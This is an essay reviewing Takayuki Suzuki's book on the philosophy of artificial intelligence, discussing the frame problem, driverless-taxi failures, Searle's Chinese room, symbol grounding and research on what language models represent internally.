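# Takayuki Suzuki's "Introduction to the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence" (人工知能の哲学入門) and the question of whether AI can think

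## What does the book ask, and how was it received?

The philosophy of artificial intelligence is concerned with whether a machine can think and what trying to build one can teach us about the human mind. Philosophers and computer scientists debated both questions from the field's early days until the 1980s, mostly with programs that followed explicit rules in mind. Then AI research stalled and the debate faded. In *人工知能の哲学入門* ("Introduction to the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence"), Suzuki (2024) returns to these questions for today's systems, which learn from data. He asks whether the new methods have overcome the fundamental problems that philosophers found in the old ones.

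Takayuki Suzuki (鈴木貴之), born in 1973, is a professor at the University of Tokyo. His Tokyo Forum speaker profile, *SUZUKI Takayuki* (2021), lists philosophy of mind as his speciality. In the title of an earlier book, from 2015, he asks why we feel pain and sadness if we are collections of atoms.

### The project behind the book

The book grew out of "Philosophy of AI 2.0", a research project that Suzuki led from October 2018 to March 2022 with public funding from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). In the project's final report, *人と情報テクノロジーの共生のための人工知能の哲学 2.0 の構築*, Suzuki observes that people were arguing about urgent practical matters, such as the law on self-driving cars, and about remote ones, such as an AI that escapes human control. Few were asking the questions in between, such as what in principle stands in the way of general AI (AI that can handle many kinds of task, as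 animals and people do) and which sorts of AI engineers could build in the meantime.

Seven researchers took part, in three groups. Suzuki's group worked on the possibilities and limits of AI, another on virtue, and the last on the idea that human thinking extends beyond the brain into the body and its tools. An English outline, JST's *Constructing Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence 2.0 for the Coexistence of Human Being*, gives the key question as "Can AI have virtue?" Virtue, in the old philosophical sense used here, is the ability to read a situation properly, feel about it as one should, and act accordingly. Suzuki took this practical ability to be what builders of general AI hope to reproduce.

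The team spent a good part of the project learning about AI. They could not find an AI researcher to teach their study sessions, so they taught themselves. From April 2019 they read a Japanese textbook on deep learning, and from October 2020 the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, a standard work of more than a thousand pages. This took longer than planned. They also interviewed AI researchers, and philosophers who had written about AI in the 1980s. Suzuki reports that the methods and aims of AI research turned out to be far more varied than the public, which tends to equate AI with deep learning, assumes. He also reports that many of the researchers thought general AI still faced a long list of unsolved problems. The interviews took place from 2019 to 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

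In January 2022 the publisher, Keiso Shobo, approved plans for two books, both due in spring 2023. The companion volume, *人工知能とどうつきあうか* ("How Should We Live with Artificial Intelligence?"), came out in July 2023 and is a collection of essays on AI as a tool, edited by Suzuki (2023). In its preface, *はじめに*, Suzuki (2023) distinguishes between seeing AI as a substitute for a person, an agent in its own right, and seeing it as an instrument that extends what people can do, like fire or the car. The essays follow the second view. *Introduction to the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in February 2024 at 236 pages, deals with the older and larger ambition of building something that thinks.

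### The basic terms and the three booms

Classical AI, also called symbolic AI, treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules. A programmer has to work out what the machine needs to know and write it down. In machine learning, the computer extracts what it needs from data instead. A neural network is one kind of model that can learn this way. It is a set of simple connected units, loosely inspired by the brain, that turns an input pattern of activity into an output pattern. Learning adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network produces the right outputs. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a deep neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

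Suzuki divides the history of the field into three booms, as Japanese writers commonly do. The first began with a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, where the field got its name. Its showpiece was Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's General Problem Solver, which could make deductions and solve puzzles once a person had put the problem into a suitable form. In the second boom, in the 1970s and 1980s, researchers aimed only at limited domains. MYCIN, an "expert system" that stored the knowledge of human specialists as rules, identified blood infections from test results and named effective drugs. During the slump that followed, research on machine learning and neural networks continued quietly. Suzuki explains that these two lines of work joined from about 2010 because computers had become fast enough to simulate large networks, the internet supplied the data, and researchers had found better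 ways to train networks of many layers. The third boom was under way by 2012, when a deep-learning system won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

### From the predictions of 1958 to the six questions

Suzuki's preface, *はじめに* (2024), opens with four predictions that Simon and Newell made in 1958, none of which was close to coming true by 1968. They predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion, computers would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem and compose music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

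Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and the best-known critic of early AI, drew the opposite conclusion in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He held that every form of intelligent behaviour involves human capacities that nobody can program, which he traced to the body and everyday common sense, and he expected hardly any further significant progress in AI. Suzuki contrasts him with Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. Matsuo wrote in 2015 that experts had split over deep learning. Many machine learning specialists saw it as one more invention in their field, and probably a passing fashion. Others, who worked on AI more broadly, thought that a machine that could find the important features in its data by itself might have overcome an essential limit of AI. Matsuo agreed with the second group. By 2019 he was writing that AI had already overcome its greatest obstacle,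 and that once machines also had a body and the ability to handle symbols, most of the principle of intelligence would be explained. Both are large requirements, and Dreyfus had rested much of his case on the body.

The predictions have fared better than seemed likely in 1972. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about thirty years later than predicted. Suzuki does not assess the other three predictions separately. Those about music and psychology are hard to judge because they depend on critics' taste and on what counts as a theory in the form of a program.

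Looking back over the field's progress up to 2023, Suzuki judges Simon and Newell somewhat too optimistic but not far off. Dreyfus's forecast of stagnation was plainly wrong, but his argument is a separate matter. He was attacking the idea that intelligence consists in following explicit rules, and much of the progress since 2012 has come from systems that nobody programmed that way. The success of deep learning can be read as a refutation of Dreyfus, or as a sign that he had correctly identified what was wrong with the older approach. Suzuki's central question is which of these readings is right, and for which of the old objections.

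To settle it, he proposes to work through six questions:

1. What basic idea lay behind the older kind of AI?
2. What problems of principle did it have?
3. How does present AI differ from it?
4. Has present AI overcome those problems?
5. If present AI has difficulties or limits of its own, what are they?
6. What clues does present AI offer for understanding human intelligence?

The fourth question is the central one. The first three prepare for it, and the fifth becomes pressing only once the fourth has some answer. The sixth is different in kind, because a machine could solve every task set for it in ways unrelated to how people solve them, and we would then learn little about ourselves from it.

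Suzuki calls the earlier debate "philosophy of AI 1.0" and his update of it "2.0". Both ask what AI can and cannot do, but in different circumstances. In 1972 AI was falling short of expectations, and Dreyfus wanted to know whether the cause was deeper than a technical problem. Fifty years later AI was moving faster than almost anyone had expected, and many people believed that general AI, or even an AI more intelligent than any human, was only a matter of time. Suzuki asks whether they are right. In a later talk, *人工知能の哲学の現在地点* ("Where the Philosophy of AI Now Stands"), he recalls that the first debate quietened down without a clear settlement.

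### What the book means by intelligence

The book is about whether machines can think, but its preface discusses only briefly what thinking is. Suzuki defines AI research as the attempt to make artefacts that have intelligence, and intelligence as the ability to produce behaviour appropriate to the environment. He adopts this definition provisionally, and uses "intelligence", "thinking" and "cognition" interchangeably unless a distinction matters.

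The definition makes the question possible to investigate, because an observer can check whether a system behaves appropriately. The answer can also come in degrees. A chess program does well in the tiny environment of a chessboard, while a crow does well in a much larger one. A program of explicit rules, a neural network and a brain all qualify if they behave appropriately, whatever their mechanism, so the definition is a sensible starting point for a book that compares methods.

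Suzuki's definition of thinking as an ability to behave appropriately leaves out consciousness. A machine could meet it without feeling anything, so a reader who thinks that thought requires awareness will say that Suzuki has changed the subject. He sets feeling aside here, though his 2015 book shows that he does not regard it as a minor topic. The definition also doesn't address whether a system that responds correctly understands what it is responding to, so the old dispute about meaning has to be taken up separately. Equating thinking with appropriate behaviour is also somewhat strained. Someone who lies still and does sums in their head is thinking, yet an onlooker sees no behaviour. The word "ability" helps, since that person could give the answer if asked, but it helps less with daydreams and idle memories.

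The word "appropriate" is also hard to define. In chess, the rules and the result determine which moves are good, but in a kitchen or on a busy road, nobody can list in advance everything that might make an action right or wrong. Much of the philosophical criticism of classical AI concerned open-ended situations like these.

### Plan, method and reception

The book has twelve chapters in four parts. Part I reviews classical AI and its fundamental problems. Its first chapter covers the basic ideas, which Suzuki divides into bottom-up and top-down processes. For this part he drew heavily on two introductions written long before deep learning, John Haugeland's *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985) and Jack Copeland's *Artificial Intelligence: A Philosophical Introduction* (1993). Parts II and III explain the main methods of current AI, especially deep learning, and consider how current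 AI differs from classical AI and what difficulties it faces. Part IV returns to those difficulties and asks what AI can contribute to an understanding of the human mind. Most of the philosophical discussion is in chapters 3 and 10, which Suzuki advises teachers to spread over several classes. Asterisks mark sections that readers can skip.

The book gives a lot of space to technical material, a choice Suzuki defends in the preface. He argues that anyone who wants to say something worthwhile about existing AI, rather than their own idea of it, has to study it, and he asks whether one could do the philosophy of physics without learning any physics. Through his project, he had learned how hard this is for people trained in the humanities, because current AI relies on complicated numerical calculation. But he had also come to believe that they can understand it reasonably well if they study the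 subjects in the right order.

The risk of this approach is that techniques become outdated faster than arguments. The preface mentions ChatGPT and other large language models only as news from 2023, whereas the abstract of Suzuki's later talk, *Updating Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence in the Age of Deep Learning*, gives language models more prominence.

Web searches for the book's title found no confirmed reviews, so its reception is unclear, though public libraries from Hokkaido to Aichi hold copies.

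This account of the book is based on its preface and its catalogue record at Japan's National Diet Library. The arguments attributed to Suzuki here come from the 2022 project report, his 2021 article "深層学習の哲学的意義" ("The Philosophical Significance of Deep Learning") in *Kagaku tetsugaku*, and his later talks. He may have put some of them differently in the book's chapters.

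## Why did rule-based AI fail, and does deep learning escape the frame problem?

Classical AI worked well when a person could write down in advance everything that mattered. Suzuki illustrates its history with the General Problem Solver, SHRDLU and MYCIN, which all succeeded under that condition and ran into trouble without it.

### Three programs and their limits

Simon and Newell's General Problem Solver compared the present state with the goal and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. If something blocked that action, removing the obstacle became a new, smaller goal. Simon and Newell gave the example of a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't start, so the parent needs a new battery, and therefore a garage. Rules of thumb like these, called heuristics, spared the program from searching every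 possible sequence of moves. In his preface to the companion volume, Suzuki explains that the program could handle only problems that fitted this pattern of guided search. Even then, a person had to prepare the problems. In the nursery example, someone must already have decided that distance matters and the colour of the car doesn't.

Terry Winograd built SHRDLU at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1970. It operated in a "microworld" of coloured blocks that existed only inside the computer. A user typed orders and questions in English, and the program moved the blocks or answered. It could work out which block the word "it" referred to. But SHRDLU had a complete record of its world, in which nothing changed unless the program moved something. Suzuki points out that an agent built this way for the real world would need countless pieces of common sense. A real block may be wet,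 glued to the table, or part of a tower that a child is still building.

MYCIN, the medical system, held several hundred rules that linked findings to conclusions with a degree of confidence. Under one rule, a bacterium's stain, shape and growth pattern counted as evidence that it was a streptococcus. In a 1979 evaluation, outside experts rated MYCIN's treatment choices at least as highly as those of doctors at Stanford, where it was built. In 1984 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, showed that if a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of cholera long before the course ended. Any doctor knows that the diarrhoea needs treatment too, but nobody had put that knowledge into MYCIN.

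The builders could have added a rule about diarrhoea, and then another for the next gap. Suzuki says that making all the necessary knowledge explicit proved extremely difficult, which is one reason researchers turned to machine learning. The frame problem suggests that patiently adding rules would not have overcome this difficulty.

### The frame problem, narrow and wide

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the frame problem in 1969 as a technical difficulty in logic. Suppose a program describes the world by a list of facts and has a rule for the effects of each action. One rule might be that moving block A onto block B puts A on B. This rule doesn't logically imply that A keeps its colour or that block C stays where it was, so the programmer has to add separate statements for these facts. With *n* actions and *m* facts that can change, the programmer may need up to *n* × *m* statements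 about what stays the same, so 50 actions and 200 facts could require 10,000.

Logicians have largely solved this version. In 1991, Raymond Reiter showed how to write, for each fact, one statement listing every action that can change it. If none of those actions occurs, the fact stays the same. The method requires a complete list of these actions, which is easy to write for a world of blocks but very hard for a street.

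Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher, gave the frame problem a wider meaning in 1984 with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. R1 pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has that fact in its memory but does not work out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of its plans. The bomb goes off when R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The last robot, R2D1, can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room ignoring thousands of consequences it has found to be irrelevant until the bomb goes off.

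R2D1 fails because checking whether something is irrelevant itself takes work. Suzuki raises this wider problem in the 2022 project report, asking how it is possible to consider only the factors that matter in a situation and simply ignore the rest.

Philosophers disagree about whether people face the frame problem too. Dennett thought AI had uncovered a deep puzzle about knowledge in general. In *「フレーム問題」の解消* ("Dissolving the Frame Problem"), Ryo Hanechi replies that it is a pseudo-problem when applied to the human mind and a real one only for AI, which will not succeed as long as the problem remains. Hanechi still expects AI researchers to learn from why people don't have it. On either view, an explanation of how people manage would be useful to engineers.

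### Why exceptions outrun rules

Suzuki gives an example from driving. A car should go if the light ahead is green, but it should stop if an ambulance is coming from the road on the right. He argues that exceptions like this can arise without limit on real roads, and that it seems impossible to write rules for all of them.

The number of possible situations grows quickly. Suppose only 20 yes-or-no features of a street scene ever matter, such as whether the light is green, an ambulance is approaching or a police officer is directing traffic. There are then 2^20, or 1,048,576, different situations. Someone who took one second to choose the right action for each would need about twelve days without sleep. With 30 features, there are over a billion situations, and the job takes 34 years.

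One rule can cover many situations, so the number of situations alone doesn't make rules unworkable. "Stop for an approaching ambulance" settles half of the million situations. But this rule has exceptions too. If the car is blocking the ambulance's only path, it should move out of the way, perhaps even past a red light. If an officer is waving the car through, it should obey the officer. Rules save labour only when they can safely leave out most features, and which features are safe to leave out depends on the situation.

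### Virtue, beauty and a two-feature painting

Suzuki connects this with virtue, the subject of his project's key question. Philosophers have generally held that no set of explicit rules captures virtue and that people acquire it through examples. Suzuki suggests that an AI would have to acquire this same ability to solve the frame problem. Other philosophers make similar claims about beauty and rationality, and the general term for what explicit rules can't capture is "uncodifiable."

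He attributes uncodifiability partly to context. A use of colour that makes one painting beautiful may spoil another with a different subject, so a painting's beauty is not simply the sum of what its features contribute. The table below illustrates this with invented scores, where 1 means the painting works and 0 means it doesn't.

| | Cheerful subject | Mournful subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Bright colours** | 1 | 0 |
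| **Muted colours** | 0 | 1 |

Adding separate points for colour and subject cannot reproduce the table, whatever points are chosen. The two successful paintings, bright-cheerful and muted-mournful, have a combined score of 2, which must be the sum of the points for bright, cheerful, muted and mournful. The combined score of the two failures is the sum of the same four numbers, so it would also have to be 2, but in the table it is 0.

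A small neural network can do it. Let *b* be 1 for bright colours and 0 for muted ones, and let *c* be 1 for a cheerful subject and 0 for a mournful one. One unit computes *b* + *c* − 1 and another computes 1 − *b* − *c*, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. The first is active only for a bright, cheerful painting and the second only for a muted, mournful one. The sum of their outputs matches the table exactly, because each unit represents a combination of features.

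Two explicit rules would also reproduce the table, but adding up separate scores would not. Rules become impractical when many features interact at once, because the number of combinations then grows as it did in the road example. A task is uncodifiable in practice only if its features are numerous and interact.

### Suzuki's two remedies

Suzuki sees two ways newer methods might cope with such properties. One is to use a deep network, which can approximate very complicated interactions between features. A programmer doesn't need to know what the interactions are, because the network learns them from examples, much as people are thought to acquire virtue.

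The other is to judge a new case by its similarity to known ones. We could place every painting in a space with a dimension for each way paintings differ, such as subject, composition and colour, and estimate the beauty of a new painting from those nearby. Statisticians call this kind of method non-parametric because it relies on the stored cases rather than on a formula with a fixed number of adjustable values.

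The small table shows a weakness in judging by similarity. If we remove the muted, cheerful painting and predict its score from its closest neighbours, we get 1, because the bright, cheerful painting and the muted, mournful one each differ from it in a single feature and both score 1. The correct score is 0. More examples would help, and so would a better measure of similarity, but choosing that measure means deciding which differences matter, which is the problem of relevance again in another form.

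Suzuki has two reservations of his own. First, models that work for judging the beauty of paintings may not work for making rational decisions, which involve logical validity, economic advantage and moral rightness together. Second, questions of beauty and goodness may not have correct answers fixed in advance, since people revise their standards when they meet new works and new cases. A network trained on the verdicts of the Paris art establishment in 1870 would probably have given the Impressionists low scores. Engineers could retrain it on later verdicts, but only after people had changed their taste. He concludes that such models offer a clue to how people can have these abilities, but not a full explanation.

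Deep learning removes one part of Dennett's problem. R2D1 ran out of time because it dealt with irrelevant consequences one by one. A trained network of the basic kind processes all its inputs together, in a fixed number of steps, and gives little weight to those that made no difference in training, so it never has to list what to ignore. Given the story of the wagon, a current language model will also readily produce the answer that the bomb comes out with the battery, although the story is famous enough to have been in its training data.

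Deep learning moves the selection of what matters into training, so the selection is only as good as the training cases. If ambulances hardly ever appear in the data, the network has little chance to learn that a siren overrides a green light. In a 2019 talk, Suzuki said that researchers still had no answer to the frame problem. That seems fair for the wide version of the problem, if an answer must explain how a system copes with situations unlike those it has learned from.

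### Would a body help?

Dreyfus argued that people acquire the necessary common sense and skills by acting in the world with a body. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how a learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named, while an experienced driver changes gear by feel, without consulting a rule. On this view, experienced drivers have no list of facts to search, because they already see the situation as one that requires braking.

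This is a good description of skill, and it fits trained networks better than it fits MYCIN. Suzuki complains that philosophers have never explained specifically how having a body solves the problem. He finds the same gap in their use of the body to explain how words get their meaning. He leaves open whether a body is necessary.

The complaint is justified. A body can explain why some things matter to an animal, since hunger makes food important and pain makes fire important. It is less obvious how a body would explain why a driver stops at a green light for an ambulance, since nothing in the driver's muscles or appetites makes a siren a reason to stop. Drivers learn that from other people and from the law, and a machine might learn it from data. Defending Dreyfus would require showing which part of the learning depends on a living body and which only on acting in the world and getting feedback.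 A driverless car senses and moves through real streets, but it has no needs of its own. Without a more exact theory, neither its success nor its failure would be clear evidence about whether Dreyfus was right.

### The evidence from driverless taxis

Driving is a better test of Suzuki's own view. In 2022 he wrote that AI could already play racing games far better than people, but struggled to handle exceptions on real roads as well as a human driver. He thought AI did best when people could clearly state a task's conditions and goals, and that the frame problem became more likely the less clearly they could state them. He wrote that driving might be one of the tasks in which AI would have difficulty replacing people.

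Driverless taxis now carry the public in more than ten American cities. In September 2026 Waymo, the sister company of Google that runs them, published results for 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have over that distance, 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand, so the figures don't show how they would do elsewhere. Within those areas, though, AI has replaced the driver and has far fewer serious crashes, so Suzuki's doubt has not held up as a forecast about ordinary driving.

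Driverless cars still have trouble with exceptional situations. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. Suzuki chose a very similar example four years earlier. Most of these incidents would not appear in Waymo's statistics, which count crashes, because a car can hold up an ambulance without hitting anything.

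Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a November incident that illustrates such a failure. California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on a freeway so that debris could be cleared. A driverless Waymo came up to the line of stopped cars, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car moved back into its lane. A human driver would understand that the gap was irrelevant because the police were deliberately blocking the road.

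Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. The company had already issued one recall over a similar fault, after cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

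School buses have been a recurring problem too. Waymo finished installing a software fix in November 2025 after its cars had passed stopped buses with their red lights flashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents dated from after it. The timing is limited evidence that the fix failed, since having more cars on the road would produce more incidents even if each car had improved. But it suggests that repairing exceptions one at a time is slow, even in systems that learn.

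These failures may not all be due to the frame problem. A car that drives through smoke may have failed to detect it, which is a fault of perception rather than of judging relevance. NHTSA also insisted that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". If so, developers could have foreseen them and collected more examples, and the failures may reflect the developers' priorities more than a fundamental limit of the technology. The freeway incident fits Suzuki's account better, because the car responded to the stopped traffic and the gap but apparently not to what the police were doing, though nobody outside the company can be sure what the software had registered.

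The cars also have human help. US senator Edward Markey (2026) told NHTSA in March that driverless-car companies rely on remote staff to guide their vehicles in difficult or uncertain situations. People therefore still make some of the hardest judgements about what matters on the road, and the cars' safety record partly reflects their work.

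## Can a machine understand what it says?

We can tell from a driverless car's movements whether it has judged a situation well. It is harder to tell whether a program understands language, because it might produce the right words without knowing what any of them mean. In his 2022 report, Suzuki reduces the older philosophical debate about AI to two problems, relevance and meaning. The best-known argument about meaning is the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle.

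### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) responded to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, people say no, although the story leaves this out. A program by Roger Schank's group at Yale could also answer such questions, using stored information about restaurants. Some AI researchers held that such a program literally understood the story, a view Searle called "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", which treats computers as tools for studying the mind.

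Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but an English rulebook tells him which symbols to hand out in response to others, based only on their shapes. The people outside know that the symbols they pass in are stories and questions about them, and they find his answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle does everything a computer would do if the rulebook were its program, but he doesn't understand the stories. He concludes that the computer wouldn't understand them either.

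In a 1990 article, Searle set the argument out in steps:

1. Programs are purely formal. They consist of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. Minds have contents. A thought is about something, such as a hamburger.
3. Handling symbols by their shape is not enough, by itself, to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for having a mind.

The room is meant to support the third step, on which the argument mostly depends. The conclusion is about programs, not machines in general. Searle regarded the brain as a machine that thinks and allowed that another machine could think if it had causal powers equal to the brain's.

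The most common answer, the "systems reply", is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the person in the room doesn't. The system includes the person, the rulebook, the notes and the stock of symbols. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, and he would still understand no Chinese.

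John McCarthy took up this answer in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He compared the person to Mr Hyde and the process running in the person's head to Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy held that Jekyll does, provided certain other conditions for understanding are met. Searle had already considered a similar idea and replied that the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which.

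Searle's inference that the process doesn't understand because the person doesn't is weak. Someone who has never heard of chess could carry out a chess program by hand, with the moves coded as numbers, and beat a good player. The process would have an ability that the person lacks. The underlying disagreement is about whether understanding is an ability of this sort. Searle complains that the systems reply begs the question, but his own answer is open to the same complaint, since it persuades only those who already think understanding must be something the person would notice.

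According to the "robot reply", putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs would connect its symbols to things. Searle answers that he could sit inside the robot too. Some of the symbols reaching him would come from the camera, and some of those he handed out would move the limbs, but he would not know this. He adds that anyone who asks for a camera and limbs has admitted that symbols and rules are not enough.

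### Suzuki's objections to Searle

Suzuki objects that Searle simply assumes that rules for handling symbols could produce natural conversation. He also objects that Searle ends up claiming that real understanding needs the biological features of the brain, a claim many philosophers reject.

The objection about conversation was reasonable when no program could hold one, but it has since lost most of its force. A language model running on a digital computer is a formal program in Searle's sense, even though nobody wrote its rules by hand, and a person could in principle carry it out with pencil and paper. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B contains 405 billion adjustable numbers. Producing one word, or piece of a word, takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 810 billion steps in total. At one step per second, the person in the room would need about 26,000 years per word.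 The room is now possible in principle, but these figures make the thought experiment less persuasive, because someone doing sums for thousands of years is in a poor position to judge whether the whole process understands anything.

The objection about biology needs a qualification, because Searle asks for causal powers equal to the brain's and leaves open whether something other than living tissue could have them. But he calls this requirement trivial, and it is, because it means only that whatever produces understanding must be able to produce it. This gives an engineer no way to tell whether silicon would work.

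Suzuki is right that the conclusion is unpopular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle was attacking functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the causal role it plays, not because of what it is made of. Functionalists will naturally reject the conclusion, but that doesn't show which step of the argument is wrong. A reader could also accept that no program is sufficient for understanding without having an opinion about biology. In *強い AI* ("Strong AI"), Yukihiro Nobuhara observes that rebuttals have kept coming even though Searle tried to answer the main ones in the original paper.

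The book's definition of intelligence as appropriate behaviour doesn't answer Searle, who grants from the start that the room's answers are perfect. By that definition the room is intelligent, at least in the small environment of written Chinese, but Searle could agree and still say he was asking whether it understands Chinese. The 2022 report does take up that question, in a different form.

### The apple and the dictionary

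Suzuki thinks the essential problem about meaning is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised in 1990 in response to Searle. A person has a body and can pick up an apple and eat it, but an AI without such contact with the world has only words defined by other words. Suzuki asks whether such an AI could truly understand what "apple" means.

Harnad compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean.

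Suppose a dictionary says that left is the opposite of right, and that turning left twice leaves a person facing the same way as turning right twice. If we swap "left" and "right" throughout, every sentence remains true, so the dictionary can't tell a learner which side is which. More text helps, because a sentence such as "most people write with their right hand" becomes false after the swap. But the learner can use that sentence only if they know something about hands and writing, and a system trained on text has to learn that from text too.

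Put this way, the problem no longer depends on what it would be like to sit in a room. Engineers can also work on it by connecting a system to cameras and arms and seeing what changes. Suzuki's example of the problem in practice is the Todai Robot, a Japanese project to build an AI that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance examination. The AI had difficulty with certain questions about conversations.

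### Dogs, cats and translation

Suzuki weighs two kinds of evidence that neural networks can avoid the problem. One comes from convolutional networks, which engineers use to recognise images. Units in the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later units respond to combinations of these, such as an ear or fur, and units deep in the network respond to dogs or cats. Nobody has given the network a definition of a dog, and Suzuki suggests that an AI might acquire concepts in this way.

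Harnad had proposed neural networks as a way to connect basic symbols with sensory input, so these results fit his account. Still, the network's concept of "dog" covers only what dogs look like in photographs, and leaves out that they bite, need feeding and can be pets. People also supplied the labels for most of the training pictures, although in 2012 Google researchers trained a network on ten million unlabelled stills from YouTube and found a unit that responded most strongly to cats' faces.

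Suzuki's other evidence comes from machine translation. A translation network turns a sentence into patterns of numbers, then produces the translation from those patterns. In 2016 Google researchers trained one network to translate between Japanese and English and between Korean and English. It could then translate between Japanese and Korean, though they had never trained it on that pair. Suzuki takes work of this kind to suggest that a network can represent meaning without explicit definitions. He also notes that the individual word turned out not to be an especially important unit in machine translation.

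He sees two ways to read this. Understanding meaning may not require grounding after all. Or the meanings of words may play no important part in translation, and possibly none in understanding language generally, in which case we can learn little from good translation about whether a machine grasps meaning. In 2022 he left the choice open and said it would depend on how the technology developed.

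One way to choose is to look at sentences that nobody can translate correctly without knowing something about the world. An example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." In French, "it" becomes *il* if it refers to the trophy and *elle* if it refers to the suitcase, so changing "big" to "small" changes the pronoun from *il* to *elle*. A translator needs to know that large things don't fit into small ones, or needs some substitute for that knowledge. Current language models handle sentences like this well, which counts against the idea that translation can ignore meaning altogether.

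Correct answers alone can't rule out that a model has picked up a word pattern that happens to give the right pronoun. Researchers therefore also have to look inside the model for a state that corresponds to some feature of the world, and check that changing this state changes the answer in the right way. They should also check whether the model can use what it has learned in a task it wasn't trained for. Passing both tests would favour the view that understanding needs no grounding through a body.

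### What researchers have found inside the models

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this kind in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), tracing the internal steps by which the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers. When they asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, largely the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active, and separate features then selected the language of the answer. When they replaced the feature for "small" with one for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in each language.

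In another test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model's features for Texas became active on the way to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than Suzuki had in 2022, because it shows that a general language model contains the go-between patterns and uses them. However, the researchers reported that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

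Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network of the same type as a language model on the movements of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the next positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on each planet, which should have been easy if it had already learned what moves the planets. Instead, its predictions followed a strange formula unlike Newton's law of gravity, and the formula changed with the sample of solar systems. The network was small and had not been trained on any physics texts, so the result doesn't carry over directly to large language models. But it shows that accurate prediction, which language models are also trained for, doesn't prove that a system has learned what produces the data.

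### Is text enough?

Philosophers and linguists draw opposite conclusions from systems like these. In *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么* ("What Did Large Language Models Such as ChatGPT Get Right?"), Yuan Yulin (2025) compares a language model to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall, and argues that it is not a Chinese room. Yuan thinks a model can rebuild an approximate picture of the world from people's enormously detailed descriptions of it. He tests the idea on sentences containing "table" and "hungry". Text records what people do with tables and what they do when they are hungry, so a model can learn how people interact with objects and with their own sensations.

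"Table" is the easier word for him. Much of what there is to know about tables concerns their use, and people write about that. A model can learn that hungry people look for food and become irritable, and can use the word "hungry" correctly without ever having felt hunger. Whether it lacks part of the word's meaning or only the feeling depends on what one takes meaning to be.

Xu Yingjin (2025), a philosopher at Fudan University, takes the sceptical side in *对大语言模型之经验论前提的反思* ("Reflections on the Empiricist Assumption of Large Language Models"). A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers that depends on which words appear near it. Xu sees this as a technical continuation of the philosophy of David Hume, who tried to explain thought in terms of sense impressions and the habits that link them. Drawing on the Japanese philosopher Kiyoshi Miki, he argues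 that this notion of experience is too thin because it leaves out imagination, the structure that a culture provides, and the ability to think about what would have happened if things had been different. He attributes the models' tendency to make things up to this lack.

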